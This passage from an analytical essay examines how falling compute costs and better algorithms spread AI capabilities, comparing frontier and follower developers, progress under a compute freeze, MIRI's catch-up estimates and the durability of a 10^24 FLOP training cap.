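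Pilz and colleagues plot dollars rather than FLOP on the horizontal axis, so both effects include cheaper hardware. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They estimate that hardware price-performance doubles about every two years, which explains a fourfold fall over that period. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ImageNet score every nine months, which explains another 40-fold. Together these give a 160-fold fall, close to the one observed. The access effect is therefore roughly the compute savings multiplied by the fall in the price of an operation.

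Their argument concerns large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies with smaller but substantial budgets, and individuals and academics with little money. Suppose these groups spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on training, and a new capability initially costs $100 million. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the companies can afford the capability after two years and the academics after four. In general,

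wait = ln(budget ratio) / ln(yearly efficiency factor)

By the fourth year, the large investors' $100 million goes 10,000 times as far as it did at the start. All three groups are on the same curve at any date, so the biggest spender always has the best model and reaches each new capability first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest investors closely and also prepare for those capabilities to spread.

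The model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to better methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because the largest developers have increased their spending fastest and can keep discoveries to themselves. Even a published method may help them more if its savings grow with compute. The third assumption overstates their advantage, because when a leader publishes a model's parameters, others get its capabilities without paying for training. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls this spread irreversible.

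Leaders can also reach a point where little improvement is possible. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so using more compute now adds almost no accuracy. The performance effect then disappears while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. But when the value comes from beating an opponent, as in financial trading, even a tiny performance gain can keep the leaders ahead.

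Not all dangerous capabilities need a lot of training compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

### A shrinking gap in loss

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, argues that cheap models will approach the leaders' performance even if the leaders keep spending more. It compares two developers who each start with a $1,000 training budget, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other's stays the same. Better chips and algorithms help both, and the gap in loss between their models first widens and then narrows. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in its research brief *AI* (2026).

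The loss curve from the earlier examples, in which reducible loss is C^(−0.1) with C in units of 10^20 FLOP, shows why. Suppose better methods double effective compute every eight months and better hardware doubles it every two years. Effective compute then grows fourfold a year for the fixed-budget model and 14.4-fold for the growing-budget model. The gap in loss between them peaks at about 0.24 after five years, then falls to 0.18 after ten and 0.11 after 15. By year 15, the growing-budget model has almost no reducible loss left, while the fixed-budget model is still improving. A single training run for the growing-budget model would by then cost about $220 billion, over 200 million times the fixed budget. The MIT researchers use the Chinchilla loss formula, so their dates differ, but the gap narrows for the same reason.

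If the ratio of compute stays constant, the gap in loss shrinks from the start. The next table compares two developers, one of whom always has 100 times the other's effective compute. It shows the gap in loss, calculated from the same curve, and the gap in benchmark accuracy, calculated from Ho and colleagues' formula with their average slope of 0.168. The benchmark has a steepness of one, and the smaller developer starts with a score of 50%.

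The last two columns show time horizons, starting from an assumed one minute for the smaller developer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the time horizon is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454, so 100 times the compute gives a horizon about eight times as long.

| Effective compute, smaller and larger developer (10^20 FLOP) | Gap in loss | Gap in accuracy | Horizon, smaller developer | Horizon, larger developer |
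|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.37 | 18 points | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| 10^3 and 10^5 | 0.18 | 11 points | 23 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 10^6 and 10^8 | 0.09 | 5 points | 8.8 hours | 71 hours |

From the top row to the bottom, the gaps in loss and accuracy shrink to about a quarter of their original size. The ratio of the time horizons stays at eight, but their difference grows from seven minutes to more than 60 hours. The columns come from separate fits to different models, so they illustrate the problem but are not a forecast. They do show that a gap can shrink in loss without shrinking in the length of task a model can complete.

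Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that convergence on a benchmark such as MMLU may reflect the test's ceiling and not general ability. They therefore add an argument that doesn't depend on any benchmark. As the gap in loss between two models shrinks, a reader needs more text to tell them apart, so users will find it harder to notice a difference.

That argument works well for short exchanges, but small differences in error rate add up over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that averages one mistake per 1,000 steps finishes 37% of the time, and one that averages one per 2,000 steps finishes 61% of the time. If both become ten times as reliable, the difference between their error rates shrinks tenfold, but on a task of 10,000 steps they again finish 37% and 61% of the time.

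The evidence on time horizons isn't strong enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and colleagues used only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated many of the horizons from benchmark scores. The curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and if that continues, the ratio of horizons will shrink too, as the MIT argument predicts. But Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson note that their model may fail if AI systems learn from synthetic data and go beyond imitating people, and that small differences can matter a lot in competition. The convergence in loss is therefore much better supported than any convergence in usefulness.

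### Progress with frozen compute

One question is how far better methods alone could raise capabilities if compute stopped growing. The answer matters for regulation and for the possibility of a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes such an explosion as accelerating progress in which AI systems improve their own software without more hardware.

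If a leading developer's compute is frozen, its progress is the performance gain at that fixed compute, so measuring it requires performance gains at today's largest budgets. Compute savings at an old score measure how much less compute the developer would need to rebuild an old model. To estimate from those savings how much better its next model could be, we would also need to know how steeply scores rise with compute at the largest budgets, where data are scarcest.

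One estimate of yearly progress under a compute freeze is the gain of about 0.3 capability units that Ho and colleagues estimated at fixed training compute. The estimate comes from years when compute was growing quickly and researchers used some of the growth to run experiments. It applies to a freeze only if discoveries would continue at the same pace without the extra experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues model what happens if they wouldn't:

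Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier by which better methods raise effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much discovery speeds up when experimental compute increases.

When compute grows steadily, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press. They projected a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued.

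The same equations describe a complete freeze. If E stays constant and A is growing at a rate g when the freeze begins, the growth rate after t years is

g / (1 + β × g × t)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been improving about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval roughly 2 to 37), so g is about 1.27. They take λ/β to be about 0.95 in a related calculation. If we also set λ to one for illustration, the rate of improvement falls to 1.7-fold a year after one year and 1.2-fold a year after five. Over the five years, methods improve sevenfold, compared with more than 500-fold if they had kept improving at the old pace. The time horizon becomes 2.4 times as long instead of about 18 times as long.

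The size of this slowdown depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers as an input, in which halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The formula is linear, so freezing compute completely would cut time-horizon growth by about 90% if staff numbers kept growing.

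Both versions state that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so neither can show that one is impossible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes instead that experimental compute stays constant while the supply of research labour grows as AI software improves, because AI systems are doing the research.

Whitfill and colleagues' historical premise, that the time horizon and compute both grew steadily, is also open to question. Ho and colleagues note that METR's data suggest the horizon's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. If compute growth didn't speed up as well, something other than compute must have contributed to the change. METR takes a middle position in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its paper on time horizons. It expects limits on compute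 to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms include reasons to raise or lower the estimate of progress after a compute freeze. Past progress was slower at a constant compute budget, which suggests there would be less progress after a freeze. But larger budgets may make new kinds of methods worth finding. If compute froze only after reaching 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many improvements that are useless at 10^27, and past gains at 10^18 FLOP would be a poor guide.

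Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the basis of recent reasoning models, may be an example of a technique whose compute savings depend on how much compute is used. A model has to solve some of the problems already before training can reward its successes, so the technique probably works badly in small models. Forethought knows of no study that measures how its savings change with compute.

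Josephson offers DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that capabilities can advance on limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours on chips weakened to comply with US export controls, while Llama 3.1's largest model took 30.84 million on better ones. This comparison measures the compute saved at a similar level of performance. It shows that a developer with less hardware could match an earlier model, but not how much better Meta's model would have been with DeepSeek's methods and all of Meta's hardware. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, so researchers may not have been able to discover them on a much smaller budget.

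### Catching up with old capabilities

The relevant number for predicting how soon many developers will be able to train today's best model is the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match it. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated this "catch-up" progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, far above the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 for training before 2023.

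MIRI fitted a separate trend at every fifth point from 5 to 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. The yearly savings ranged from about twofold at 50 points to 30,000-fold at 45 points, with a median of 16-fold. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the slopes. The weights reflect the author's judgement and are zero for thresholds of 50 and above, where there were few models.

The average depends heavily on the 45-point threshold. Without it, the same weights give savings of about 25-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model past that threshold, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with much less estimated compute. The post acknowledges that the field didn't make a tenfold algorithmic advance in a week. The median barely depends on this threshold, so it is the safer figure.

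Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, was the commenter who first blamed the result on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1's largest model. He withdrew that claim after a recalculation without them gave a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median. He still considered the method unreliable because its results vary widely between thresholds, and noted that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions. The author replied that most of the individual results are still well above threefold.

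Shah also objected that reasoning models improve their scores by using more compute to answer each question, which doesn't count as training compute. In the post's own example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction a year. But it writes much longer answers and costs more to run. The author considers running costs a minor concern for catastrophic misuse, because a single harmful task is usually cheap. Shah thinks they matter for ordinary commercial work, which seems right, since a company pays them on every task.

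The author's and Shah's forecasts were closer to each other than the argument suggests. In September 2025, the model that reached 65 points with the least compute was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For the same score a year later, the author predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold saving, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold saving. Both expected catch-up to be several times faster than the older estimate.

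Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the capability is possible and can train on text that a leading model has written. Distilled models are trained this way, so Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate of frontier progress, while MIRI kept them in. Leaving them out suits a measure of frontier progress, since a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, and keeping them in suits a measure of catch-up.

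We can check whether the frontier could also be improving at the catch-up rate. At Ho and colleagues' average slope of 0.168, a 60-fold yearly compute saving would add 0.69 units of capability. The best models in their data gained 0.69 units a year after April 2024, which would leave no gain from the growth in training compute. A 16-fold saving would add 0.47 units and leave 0.22 for compute, which corresponds to compute growing a plausible 3.8-fold a year. At LLaMA 3.1's lower slope of 0.12, however, even a 60-fold saving would fit. The check suggests that 60-fold is too fast for the frontier but can't exclude it.

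The catch-up rate strongly affects how long a limit on training compute would stay effective. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability currently needs 10^26. By the earlier formula, it would fit under the cap after 4.2 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, 1.7 years if it fell 16-fold, and 1.1 years if it fell 60-fold. Forethought argues that the cap would last longer than the usual estimates imply if most savings shrink at small budgets. The MIRI estimate suggests it would last less long, but that estimate includes models that learned from larger ones, and a universal cap would stop developers from training new models above the limit for smaller ones to learn from.
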